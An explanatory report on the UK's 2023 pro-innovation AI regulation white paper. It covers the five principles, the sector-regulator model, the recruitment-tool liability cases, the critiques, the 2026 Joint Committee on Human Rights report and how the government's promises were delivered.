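# The UK's 2023 white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation"

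## What the white paper proposed and why

In March 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper on how the government intended to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). White papers contain policy proposals, often ahead of legislation, and have no legal force. DSIT proposed that existing regulators, each responsible for a sector or a field of law, apply five principles to AI, while staff in central government watched for risks and gaps. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate new law.

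Those public bodies are the existing regulators, each with a remit and legal powers. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices. Their powers are uneven. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation that breaches data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaches equality law.

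### From policy paper to white paper

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport outlined the plan in July 2022, in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). No UK law was explicitly about AI. Data protection, equality and other rules covered parts of it, in what officials called a patchwork. Businesses often could not tell which laws applied to an AI product, and small firms without lawyers fared worst. Several regulators might police the same use of a system for the same reason. Some regulators had done far more about AI than others. Some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit, such as the effect of deepfakes (synthetic media that can pass for real recordings) on democratic debate.

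Over 130 organisations and individuals answered the call for views that followed. There was strong support for leaving AI to the regulators who knew each sector. But some respondents feared that principles without legal force could not be enforced, and many wanted more central coordination than the "small coordination layer" then on offer. Ministers responded to both complaints in the white paper, saying they expected to place a legal duty on regulators and giving central government many more tasks.

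They also drew on a review of digital regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. According to the trade body techUK, the Chancellor commissioned the review in the 2022 Autumn Statement and accepted all nine recommendations in the March 2023 Budget. In the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), Vallance counted more than ten regulators with digital technologies in their direct remit, often with overlapping mandates. His example was a company launching a space mission, which needs one licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, another from the communications regulator Ofcom, and possibly an export licence. He recommended a multi-regulator sandbox for AI, a scheme in which firms try out new products under supervision and relaxed rules. He thought the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the top places to build foundational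 AI companies.

Vallance also reported "a greater risk from regulating too early", and ministers cited him on this when explaining why they would not legislate yet. However, he had presented it as the view of industry and offered no separate evidence for it.

DSIT wanted the framework to drive growth and prosperity, increase public trust in AI, and strengthen the UK's position as a global leader in the field. Trust was meant to support growth, since people who distrust AI are reluctant to use it. DSIT still saw the patchwork of existing laws as the problem. In the accompanying *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), its officials identified at least 18 legal frameworks that indirectly control AI in the UK. The white paper gives the example of a fictional insurer that wants to use an algorithm to set premiums. The insurer has to work out, with little help, what data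 protection, equality, consumer and financial services law each require of the algorithm.

### What counts as AI

Ministers described AI by two characteristics instead of giving it a fixed legal definition. "Adaptivity" means a system learns patterns from data, often ones people cannot easily discern, and may come to make inferences its programmers did not foresee, so its results are hard to explain. "Autonomy" means some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. An automated triage system in healthcare has both characteristics. It predicts a patient's condition from medical data and recommends treatment, perhaps directly to the patient, and if the advice is wrong, it is unclear who is liable.

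The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had weighed two alternatives in 2022. The first was a relatively fixed definition of AI, like the one in the EU's draft law. Such a definition helps when many countries need the same rules, but officials thought the EU's was too coarse and feared it would hinder innovation. The second was to set no boundaries and let each regulator decide what to cover. Businesses and the public would then have had no consistent idea of what the rules applied to, and courts might have ended up defining AI case by case, differently in each sector.

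Under the chosen approach, regulators write their own detailed definitions of AI based on the two characteristics. This is workable because ministers planned no rules for AI as such, whereas a law that placed duties on every "AI system" would have to define the term exactly. Regulators' definitions could still diverge, and the government undertook to monitor this.

### Regulating uses, through existing regulators

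DSIT proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because risk depends on how AI is used. It opposed classing all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, since some of it, such as software that identifies superficial scratches on machinery, may be fairly low risk. It also argued that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop should not be regulated in the same way as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Regulators had added that risk assessments should include the benefits lost by not using AI, which can be large in healthcare or heavy industry.

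Ministers rejected a single central list of risks and remedies for all sectors. Officials had argued in the 2022 paper that such a list would treat similar-looking systems alike even when their risks differed, would soon be out of date, and would ignore regulators' knowledge of their own fields. They admitted that the alternative would be less uniform. The five principles were meant to compensate for this. Under them, AI systems should be safe and secure, organisations should be open about using AI and able to explain its decisions, the results should be fair, someone should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions.

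Existing regulators would apply these principles within their remits. A new AI regulator for all sectors, DSIT argued, "would introduce complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with the work of the expert bodies already in place. Cost was the other argument. In DSIT's impact assessment, officials compared three courses of action with doing nothing:

| Option | Net cost over ten years | Direct cost to business per year |
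|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators with advisory principles only | £167.6 million | £18.4 million |
| Existing regulators with a duty to have due regard, plus central functions (preferred) | £351.1 million | £29.7 million |
| A new AI regulator, with requirements modelled on the draft EU law | £7,510.1 million | £834.3 million |

A good part of this enormous gap comes from what officials assumed and left out. They assumed that compliance would cost each AI business a tenth as much under the preferred option as under a new regulator. The only benefit they expressed in money was the extra demand for AI that greater trust would bring, so the totals exclude any harm that stricter rules might prevent. They conceded elsewhere in the document that the new regulator would bring consumers the greatest benefits, and warned that they could not yet estimate the impacts accurately.

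Officials drew in part on Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, in which the consultancy estimated that adjusting sector rules would reduce UK AI revenue by less than a central regulator would. EU-style rules would plausibly cost business more, but these figures are not enough to determine whether the rules would be worth the cost.

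### Principles first, a legal duty perhaps later

The government planned to issue the principles as non-statutory guidance, with no Act of Parliament obliging anyone to follow them. Ministers argued that new legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. Officials accepted that if a risk appeared that existing law did not cover, a new law to deal with it would take time. They thought this delay tolerable because Parliament can pass targeted legislation quickly by international standards.

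DSIT expected to introduce a duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have to demonstrate that it had taken the principles into account, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action.

The duty would not give regulators new enforcement powers either. DSIT's officials used the principle of fairness as an example. If an AI supplier acted in a way that seemed unfair but broke no existing law, the regulator could not stop it. The regulator could tell central government that its powers fell short, and ministers might then make the case for changing the law. If a possible breach of existing law also went against a principle, officials expected the regulator to give that case priority.

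Ministers said they would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. A few respondents in 2022 had asked the government to define the point at which a voluntary regime would become statutory. The white paper sets no such threshold, but it includes a plan to publish any that officials identify later.

### The seven central functions

DSIT gave central government seven tasks, which it called central functions:

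- Monitoring, assessment and feedback: gather data on how the framework performs across the economy and advise ministers on changes.
- Coherent implementation of the principles: write guidance for regulators, find out where their remits, powers or skills fall short, and sort out conflicting interpretations.
- Cross-sectoral risk assessment: keep a register of AI risks for the whole economy, rank them, and identify those that nobody adequately covers.
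- Support for innovators: help firms find their way through the rules, partly by means of the sandbox.
- Education and awareness: give guidance to businesses and inform the public.
- Horizon scanning: follow new trends in AI together with researchers and industry.
- International alignment: compare the UK's approach with foreign rules and technical standards, so that firms can trade across borders.

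The whole framework depends on monitoring and risk assessment, because ministers put off most of the difficult decisions and said in each case that evidence from the framework would guide them. They had yet to decide whether regulators needed a duty, whether regulators' powers were sufficient, which firm in a supply chain should answer for harm, and what to do about foundation models (AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks). If nobody collects that evidence, nothing will prompt ministers to decide, and the provisional arrangement will stay in place by default.

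When AI is split among many regulators, each watching its own field, no one may be responsible for a risk that cuts across fields. DSIT wanted the central team's risk assessment to find such risks and propose who should handle them. The assessment would include "high impact but low probability" risks, among them existential risks from artificial general intelligence. In 2022 the government had planned to steer regulators away from hypothetical risks, so this was a change of emphasis, at least for the central team.

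The government would run these functions itself at first, which left ministers judging their own policy. DSIT acknowledged that an independent body might run them better in the longer term. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out in its explainer *Artificial intelligence* that the approach also relies on every regulator maintaining its own expertise as AI develops.

According to the impact assessment, the framework would start before the central functions were in place, with existing government teams doing that work in the meantime. It would also start without the duty. The first phase would therefore look much like the advisory option in the table's first row, which officials had labelled "do minimum" and decided against.

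### The contrast with the EU AI Act

The European Union chose to sort AI systems by risk and set legal duties accordingly. The 2021 draft of its AI Act, on which DSIT's officials modelled the option with a new regulator, would ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring people for trustworthiness. High-risk systems, such as those that score exams, would have to pass an assessment before reaching the market and meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Systems that interact directly with people would have to meet transparency requirements, and everything else would fall under a voluntary code. Companies could be fined up to 6% of their global revenue. The UK plan had no central list of high-risk uses, no new penalties and no new legal duties placed directly on businesses.

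Officials cited the EU's draft AI Act as an example of rigidity. The European Commission had proposed it before the release of ChatGPT, and the officials thought it would be very hard to change. However, EU lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models before the Act's publication in July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

DSIT's worry about the burden on business has proved better founded, since the EU itself postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems have not changed, and Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a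 Frozen Problem* that Brussels had only given itself more time. The UK and the EU still disagree about how to regulate AI, but companies will not feel the full difference for high-risk uses until those dates.

### Who welcomed the plan

Industry had asked for flexibility, and the industry figures quoted in the UK government's press release of 29 March 2023, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation in first artificial intelligence white paper*, welcomed the proposal. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of the AI company DeepMind and a member of the government's AI Council, said that a context-driven approach would help regulation keep pace with the technology. Grazia Vittadini of Rolls-Royce expected the proposal to let the company keep innovating in safety-critical industrial AI. Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the professional body for computing, was pleased that it would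 be more flexible than the EU's proposal. Sue Daley of techUK also welcomed it, but said the government now had to build up regulators' capacity and expertise.

The government received 409 responses to its consultation on the white paper and published its reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, February 2024). In the foreword, the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the approach, as had AI start-ups and many people in academia and civil society.

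These endorsements are good evidence of what AI companies wanted but weaker evidence that the plan would protect the public, because the government selected them and the companies stood to avoid the costs of stricter rules. Academic opinion was more divided. In the 2023 journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, researchers credited the sector-led approach with several novel initiatives well suited to their context, and thought more might follow. But they were uneasy about central government's growing wish to promote innovation by weakening checks.

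## How regulators apply the five principles, and the gaps critics found

DSIT took the five principles largely from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The principles are general, so a regulator has to work out what "fairness" means for an insurer or a hospital, publish guidance on it, and rely on existing law to enforce it. In Annex A of the white paper, DSIT suggested how regulators might do this, often by referring firms to voluntary technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

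### What each principle means

Under the principle of safety, security and robustness, an AI system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the people responsible should keep reassessing its risks. Product safety law applies to toys, electrical equipment and medical devices that contain AI, but DSIT warned that AI might bring substantial new risks that those rules do not address. DSIT wanted every regulator to assess how likely AI was to endanger people in its field, even where safety is a marginal concern. Annex A suggests that regulators recommend a risk management framework and refer firms to the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on securing machine learning.

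Under the principle of appropriate transparency and explainability, transparency means telling the relevant people how, when and why an organisation uses AI, and explainability means that they can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Data protection law covers much of this principle because it requires organisations to tell people what they do with personal data. In Annex A, officials proposed that regulators set expectations for what firms disclose about a system's purpose, data and logic, and about who is accountable for its results.

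The amount of explanation an AI system needs depends on who is asking. In DSIT's example of a self-driving car, the engineer has to understand the system well enough to test and improve it, while the passenger only has to understand it well enough to use it safely. After a crash, a regulator may need to know how the car made its decision to determine who was responsible. DSIT accepted that it is not always possible to explain an AI system's reasoning in terms people understand, and asked only for as much explanation as current methods allow. Regulators may therefore expect less explanation of the most opaque systems, unless they treat opacity as a reason not to use a system for high-risk decisions.

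Fairness has the firmest legal basis of the five principles. Under this principle, AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes. DSIT listed laws for regulators to consider, including the Equality Act 2010, the Human Rights Act 1998, data protection law, consumer and competition law, and sector rules such as the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. Public authorities also have a legal duty to consider equality in their work. Since fairness means something different in each of these fields, DSIT expected regulators to define it for their sectors and to write joint guidance where their remits overlap. Under Annex A, regulators should also consider requiring organisations to justify decisions to the people affected when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects.

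The principle of accountability and governance concerns who is responsible for an AI system. Organisations should be able to show that they have kept the system under control, for example by documenting key decisions, assessing its impact or allowing audits. Data protection law already requires something similar of organisations that decide how to use personal data. Annex A leaves regulators to determine who is accountable for complying with the law and the principles, but DSIT admitted that responsibility is difficult to assign in AI supply chains, where one company may train a model, another build a product on it and a third use the product.

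Contestability and redress means people, including those who never chose to use an AI system, can challenge its harmful decisions. Regulators were to explain where to complain and which formal remedies exist, and to encourage firms to offer their own simple ways to contest decisions. Of the five principles, this one adds the least to existing law. DSIT wrote that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

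Regulators cannot always apply the five principles in full. Testing a system for fairness may require sensitive personal data. For example, a firm that wants to know whether its software disadvantages disabled people first has to know who is disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of health data. DSIT treated compliance with that law as part of fairness, so the conflict is within the fairness principle itself. The Data Protection Act 2018 permits some equality monitoring with such data, under conditions, but the firm still has to persuade people to provide it. Explainability can also conflict with performance, because the most accurate model may be the hardest to explain.

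### A tool that shortlists job applicants

Recruitment is a good test of the principles because several laws apply to it and no single regulator is in charge. The white paper describes a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. The software could discriminate against groups that employers have shut out of certain jobs in the past.

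Software can produce discriminatory results without any information about an applicant's sex or race. Suppose an employer has mostly hired men and trains a tool on those decisions. The tool may learn to favour unbroken employment records, which women are less likely to have because they more often take time out to raise children. Under the Equality Act this can be indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The practice is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

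DSIT expected the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office to write joint guidance with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which policed recruitment agencies. The guidance could cover what companies should disclose about the hiring tool, how to check their suppliers, how to detect and reduce bias, and how to let applicants challenge a decision. It could also refer companies to technical standards on transparency and bias. A company that followed it would know what each regulator wanted, which was DSIT's aim for the framework.

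Regulators can do more than advise when a problem falls under a law they enforce. The Information Commissioner's Office audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking. The regulator could audit the companies, and make almost 300 recommendations to them, because the tools processed personal data. The audit is good evidence that existing law applies to some of the firms that build AI products as well as the employers who buy them.

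The government's second fictional case, from DSIT's 2024 response to the consultation, is less reassuring. A rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim over a job at Count Your Pennies Ltd. The bias came from a foreign company's foundation model, but liability falls on the last firm in the supply chain. The table draws on both cases to trace a shortlisting tool from the training of the model to the applicant's claim.

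| Step | Principle most relevant | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer trains a foundation model | Safety, security and robustness | Regulators can recommend testing and good documentation | No regulator can require tests before release |
| Another company builds a shortlisting tool on the model | Fairness | Guidance and standards describe how to look for bias | The company may lack the data to test for bias or the access to correct it |
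| An employer buys and uses the tool | Accountability and governance | The employer knows to question its supplier and assess the impact | The employer carries the liability but knows least about the model |
| The tool rejects an applicant | Appropriate transparency and explainability | The applicant can learn that the employer used AI, and why it rejected the application | The explanation may be too vague to reveal discrimination |
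| The applicant claims discrimination | Contestability and redress | Guidance explains where to complain or bring a claim | The applicant has no new right and still has to find evidence |

There are reasons to hold the employer liable. It chose the tool and made the hiring decision, and the applicant can sue a company in the UK without working out who trained the model. The developer also cannot foresee every way other companies will use its model. But an employer that pays compensation cannot fix a model it does not control, and other employers may keep using tools with the same fault. If the developer bears none of the cost, it has little financial reason to look for the bias. An employer could try to recover the money through its contract with the supplier, but a small firm is unlikely to get such terms from a large technology company.

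DSIT decided in the white paper that it was too soon to change who is liable along the supply chain. That decision matters in the Count Your Pennies case because better guidance would help the employer ask the right questions before buying the tool, but would not give it access to the developer's training data. By 2024 ministers were considering binding requirements for developers of the most capable models, but these would not cover many of the companies that supply recruitment software.

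### Redress, coverage and enforcement

Most respondents to DSIT's consultation said that people could not get adequate redress for harm from AI. A majority also agreed that requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would improve transparency. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any disclosure would improve transparency a little. In a July 2023 correction, DSIT removed from an annex a stricter version of the question, which was whether disclosure would "adequately ensure" transparency.

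Ministers said regulators should clarify the existing routes to redress. This helps people who have a good claim but do not know where to take it, though it does much less for those who cannot afford a court case or cannot find out what the system did. DSIT was unsure whether consumer law would protect people enough from faulty AI products, or how far the law on civil wrongs would cover what consumer law missed.

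In written evidence to Parliament, the consultancy Handley Gill gave the example of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. No regulator had taken public action against the force, so the legal challenge depended on a member of the public and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch being willing to sue. The Equality and Human Rights Commission got permission to intervene in the case and argued that the police policy was incompatible with human rights.

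Rejected applicants may also lack the evidence to bring a claim. Under the Equality Act, a claimant must establish facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place before the employer has to disprove it. An applicant who knows nothing about the software may be unable to do this. One submission to a later parliamentary inquiry, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, recommended reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination and making bias assessments compulsory for high-risk systems. Reversing the burden would help applicants, but it could also make employers liable for weak claims if they cannot get an explanation from their suppliers either.

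In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, published *Regulating AI in the UK*, a thorough early critique of the plan. It examined how much of the economy regulators covered, whether they were able to do the job, and whether the government was acting urgently enough. It found that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, that oversight was uneven in education and policing, and that much of central government's use of AI was not directly supervised by any regulator. Its recommendations included a clear statement of people's rights when they deal with AI, and it asked ministers to consider an AI ombudsman to handle complaints.

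These findings are a serious problem for a plan that relies on existing regulators, because the principles have no effect where no regulator applies them. In 2023, the government said the central functions would identify such gaps. In January 2025, the next government promised to help regulators write guidance for their sectors, partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Neither measure gives a regulator authority over a new area. In October 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still heard that regulators lacked the scope to deal with technology in schools (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

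Critics also objected that nobody has to enforce the principles, and the government responded by pointing to its plan to give regulators a duty to have due regard to them. The objection matters less in the recruitment case, where the Equality Act already forbids the discrimination and the applicant's main difficulty is proving it.

Some respondents wanted human rights added to the list of principles. DSIT had placed them under fairness, saying that AI should not produce discriminatory outcomes that contravene the Human Rights Act, and relied on existing law for the rest. The Act binds public authorities directly, but not a private recruitment company. Some rights also fit poorly under fairness. A facial recognition system that made equally few mistakes with every ethnic group could still invade the privacy of everyone who walked past the camera.

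### The Joint Committee's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected people from such harms. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concluded that the law was "patchy and confused", that people would suffer harm without redress, and that the government should introduce an AI bill.

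The committee found gaps at every stage. UK regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or stop the release, even if they consider the risk unacceptable. Developers cooperate only voluntarily with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI but none was dedicated to it, and that Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could neither refuse nor pre-approve an AI product.

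People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, and the system's opacity makes it hard to establish what caused a harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Organisations often respond to such concerns by having a person review the system's output. The committee thought this was not enough on its own, because a reviewer who merely approves the software's recommendations has no meaningful part in the decision.

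When an AI system causes harm, it may be unclear who is liable, and the same fault can affect many people before anyone corrects it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, though these organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to prevent the harm. The Count Your Pennies case is an example. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, which in that case would include the model's developer.

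The bill it proposed would set obligations according to risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, among them a ban on inferring people's emotions. The committee described the main ones in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026):

- Parliament should ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on the details, and require prior approval for other uses that pose a high risk to those rights.
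- Companies that design, develop or deploy AI should have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with stricter requirements where the risk is more serious.
- Organisations should have to disclose when and how they use AI systems that can significantly affect people.
- The law should give people stronger protection against the misuse of automated decisions.
- A single independent AI regulator should receive concerns, monitor harms, set codes of practice and penalise wrongdoing.

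Disclosure and the duties on developers would help the rejected applicant most. Disclosure would tell applicants that software had assessed them. The duties would give the company that trained the model part of the work of preventing bias, although a UK regulator might struggle to enforce them against a company with no presence in the country. A new regulator would give applicants one place to raise a concern, but it would have to divide its work with the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. DSIT had warned in 2023 that this kind of overlap would cause confusion. The committee thought the existing arrangement was already confusing, and its evidence of harms that existing regulation doesn't cover is stronger than DSIT's prediction that a new body would add to the confusion.

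The government had two months to respond. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a different committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but committed to none of them (Narayan, 2026). The deadline of 14 November passed without a reply. Three days later ten signatories, most of them from campaign groups, complained to the Prime Minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government was overlooking human rights. On 18 November another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

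The government replied to the human rights report on 20 November, stressing the role of specialist regulators. This was the white paper's original argument, and it is a good one on expertise, because a medical regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a general AI regulator would. It is less convincing on powers, because Andrew Breeze of Ofcom had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that his organisation could regulate AI only when someone deploys or uses it, and only in the sectors Parliament has assigned to Ofcom.

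## What the government promised by when, and what it delivered

The white paper divided its timetable into the first six months after publication on 29 March 2023, the next six, and "12 months or more". DSIT wanted to start some of the work before the consultation closed on 21 June because it thought the UK had to act quickly to remain one of the best places to start an AI company.

The government published its response on 6 February 2024, ten months into the timetable. The table compares each promise with the status DSIT reported that day.

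| Promise in March 2023 | Deadline | Position in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the consultation | End of September 2023 | Published on 6 February 2024 |
| Issue guidance to regulators on the principles | End of September 2023 | First version published on 6 February 2024, updates planned by summer |
| Publish an AI Regulation Roadmap, with plans for a sandbox pilot | End of September 2023 | A list of actions inside the response, with an advisory hub due in spring |
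| Encourage key regulators to publish guidance on the principles | End of March 2024 | Regulators asked to publish AI strategies by 30 April |
| Publish proposals for monitoring the framework, for consultation | End of March 2024 | Targeted consultation planned for spring |
| Deliver a first version of every central function | After March 2024 | Risk team recruited, steering committee due in spring |
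| Publish a draft register of AI risks, for consultation | After March 2024 | Targeted consultation planned for 2024 |
| Publish the first monitoring and evaluation report | After March 2024 | Not on the list of actions |
| Publish an updated roadmap | After March 2024 | Not on the list of actions |

The right-hand column covers events only up to early 2024. The plans it lists show what ministers intended but do not show whether they were carried out. The government changed in July 2024, so anything due in the second half of that year became the responsibility of ministers who had not promised it.

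The government's response to the consultation was more than four months late. DSIT had 409 written responses to 33 questions to analyse, and it also spoke to 364 people in workshops and meetings. The delay let DSIT include the results of the AI Safety Summit, which took place in November 2023, after the deadline. DSIT published its guidance for regulators on the same day as the response, so that was late too.

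DSIT had promised a roadmap document naming the organisations that would help run the central functions, the existing schemes it would expand, and its plans for a sandbox. It published only a section of the response, listing 24 actions for 2024. Only one action has an exact date, the regulators' deadline of 30 April. Others are due by a season or the end of the year, and several, including the review of gaps in regulators' powers, would continue "on an ongoing basis", so they have no deadline to miss. The white paper's third phase, which contained the risk register and the monitoring report, also had a start date but no end date.

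### Two requests for regulators' plans

DSIT wrote to 13 regulators and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of the business department, to ask for the strategies. It encouraged them to cover the steps they were taking on the white paper, the AI risks in their sectors, their plans for the next 12 months, and how their current skills compared with what they needed.

The comparison of skills was probably the most valuable of these. DSIT's research had found that many regulators had gaps in their technical knowledge of AI, their understanding of how one use of AI can fall under several sets of rules, and their information about the markets they oversee. A published self-assessment would let outsiders see which regulators were ready. But DSIT let each regulator decide the form and substance of its strategy, which makes the strategies harder to compare.

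DSIT did not ask the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate for a strategy, even though it had expected the inspectorate to help write joint guidance on hiring tools. However, the government planned to update its own guidance on AI in recruitment in spring 2024.

To show that regulators were already acting, DSIT cited the Competition and Markets Authority's review of foundation models, the Information Commissioner's Office's new guidance on fairness, and the medicines regulator's programme on AI in medical devices. The medical devices programme dates from 2021, two years before the white paper, and DSIT counted both it and the fairness guidance among "existing plans" that fit the white paper's approach. These examples show that regulators can apply existing law to AI, but they are weak evidence that the white paper caused them to do so.

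In January 2026, the science and business secretaries made a second request, asking each regulator for a plan by May 2026 (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). They used a template letter, which some departments changed slightly for their own regulators.

| | February 2024 request | January 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bodies | 14 | 19 |
| Main subject | Applying the principles and dealing with AI risks | Enabling safe innovation with AI |
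| Assessment of the regulator's own skills | Yes | Not in the template |
| Follow-up | Plans for the next 12 months | A yearly report on innovation and growth |

The template does not include the five principles. It does include safety, because ministers argued that people will adopt AI only if they are confident it is safe. But the yearly reports are to cover how a regulator's approach "has enabled innovation and growth", and a regulator could write a good report without mentioning anyone harmed by AI in its sector.

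The list of recipients also changed. According to DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), ministers chose regulators in sectors where AI has the most potential, such as life sciences, finance and law. They added several, including the Civil Aviation Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Environment Agency, and left out Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which were both on the 2024 list. The EHRC may have been left out because its work cuts across all sectors, but the omission is still odd because the EHRC enforces the equality law on which the fairness principle largely rests.

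Some of Kendall and Kyle's requests were practical and new. They asked regulators to make their approval processes work for AI products that are regularly updated after approval, and to consider whether anonymised or synthetic data could be made available to developers. But they also asked for "adequate guidance explaining how existing rules apply" to AI. In the white paper, the government had wanted similar guidance from key regulators by March 2024. Almost two years after that date, ministers evidently thought some of it was still missing or inadequate.

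The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority replied before the deadline with a letter of 1 April, *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026).

### Money and skills

The plan gave existing regulators more work, so it also had to equip them to do it. Nearly all consultation respondents agreed that regulators were the right bodies to apply the principles, but argued that the government would first have to improve regulators' capabilities. Over a quarter of the regulators that answered a question about support said more AI expertise would help.

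DSIT had suggested a shared pool of AI experts for regulators to draw on, and a majority of respondents thought this would be the most effective way to fill the gaps. DSIT dropped the idea and announced a £10 million fund instead. Regulators had told officials that they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and support that respected their independence. Their argument has some merit, since an expert shared between a nuclear regulator and an exams regulator would have to learn a lot about each field. But the fund leaves small regulators competing for the same scarce specialists, which a pool would have avoided.

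The £10 million fund was small for the job. Divided equally among the 14 bodies that DSIT asked for strategies, it comes to about £700,000 each, though DSIT intended to favour regulators with less AI expertise. For comparison, the government announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs on the same day, and *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* puts the government's investment in the AI Safety Institute at £100 million. DSIT also promised to look at more flexible pay for specialists and to connect regulators with publicly funded AI researchers, but the list of actions gave no budget for either.

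Julian David, chief executive of techUK, welcomed the response in the same press release but said the next task was to deliver the money and get the central function "up and running".

### From a sandbox to an advice service

Ministers had accepted Vallance's recommendation of a multi-regulator sandbox, and the case for one was reasonable. The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox had worked with over 800 businesses and, according to an estimate DSIT cited, brought their products to market 40% faster on average.

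DSIT considered four sandbox designs, which differed in whether they covered one sector or several and involved one regulator or several. It preferred to start with one sector and several regulators, then expand, because products such as generative AI models are used in many sectors at once. It also preferred to have technologists and regulatory experts advise firms for several months, which it expected to produce benefits sooner than a test environment, and put off the test environment.

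By February 2024 the project had become the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service due to open that spring. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which regulators of digital services coordinate their work, would run it. DSIT named Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office as the regulators behind the hub.

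The hub was designed to give advice, which DSIT had said it wanted first, so it was less of a retreat than it looks. It could help a firm whose product raises questions of both data protection and financial regulation, like the fictional insurer in the white paper. It would do less for a company selling diagnostic software, since none of the four regulators oversees medical devices.

Sandboxes were also supposed to show the government how its framework worked in practice and which rules held back products for no good reason. The advice service that replaced them can show where firms are confused, but not what happens when a regulator relaxes a rule, because it doesn't involve relaxing any.

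The idea of a sandbox survived the change of government. In 2025 ministers proposed a successor, the AI Growth Lab, and in January 2026 Kendall and Kyle encouraged regulators to set up their own sandboxes where uncertainty about the rules was holding back AI.

### The central functions lose their department

The government made more early progress on the central functions than on much else it had promised. The number of government staff working on AI rose from about 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of that year. DSIT recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to assess AI risks across the economy. It also planned a steering committee for government and key regulators to share knowledge, and a review with other departments of whether regulators' powers and remits were sufficient.

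The team's main product was to be the register of AI risks, which DSIT described as "a single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups. DSIT was also considering a risk management framework like the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The white paper promised to publish a draft of the risk register for consultation, but the government's response promised a "targeted consultation" instead. The plan for monitoring the framework changed in the same way. Officials can get good advice from a chosen group, perhaps faster, but people outside that group cannot point out risks missing from a draft they have not seen.

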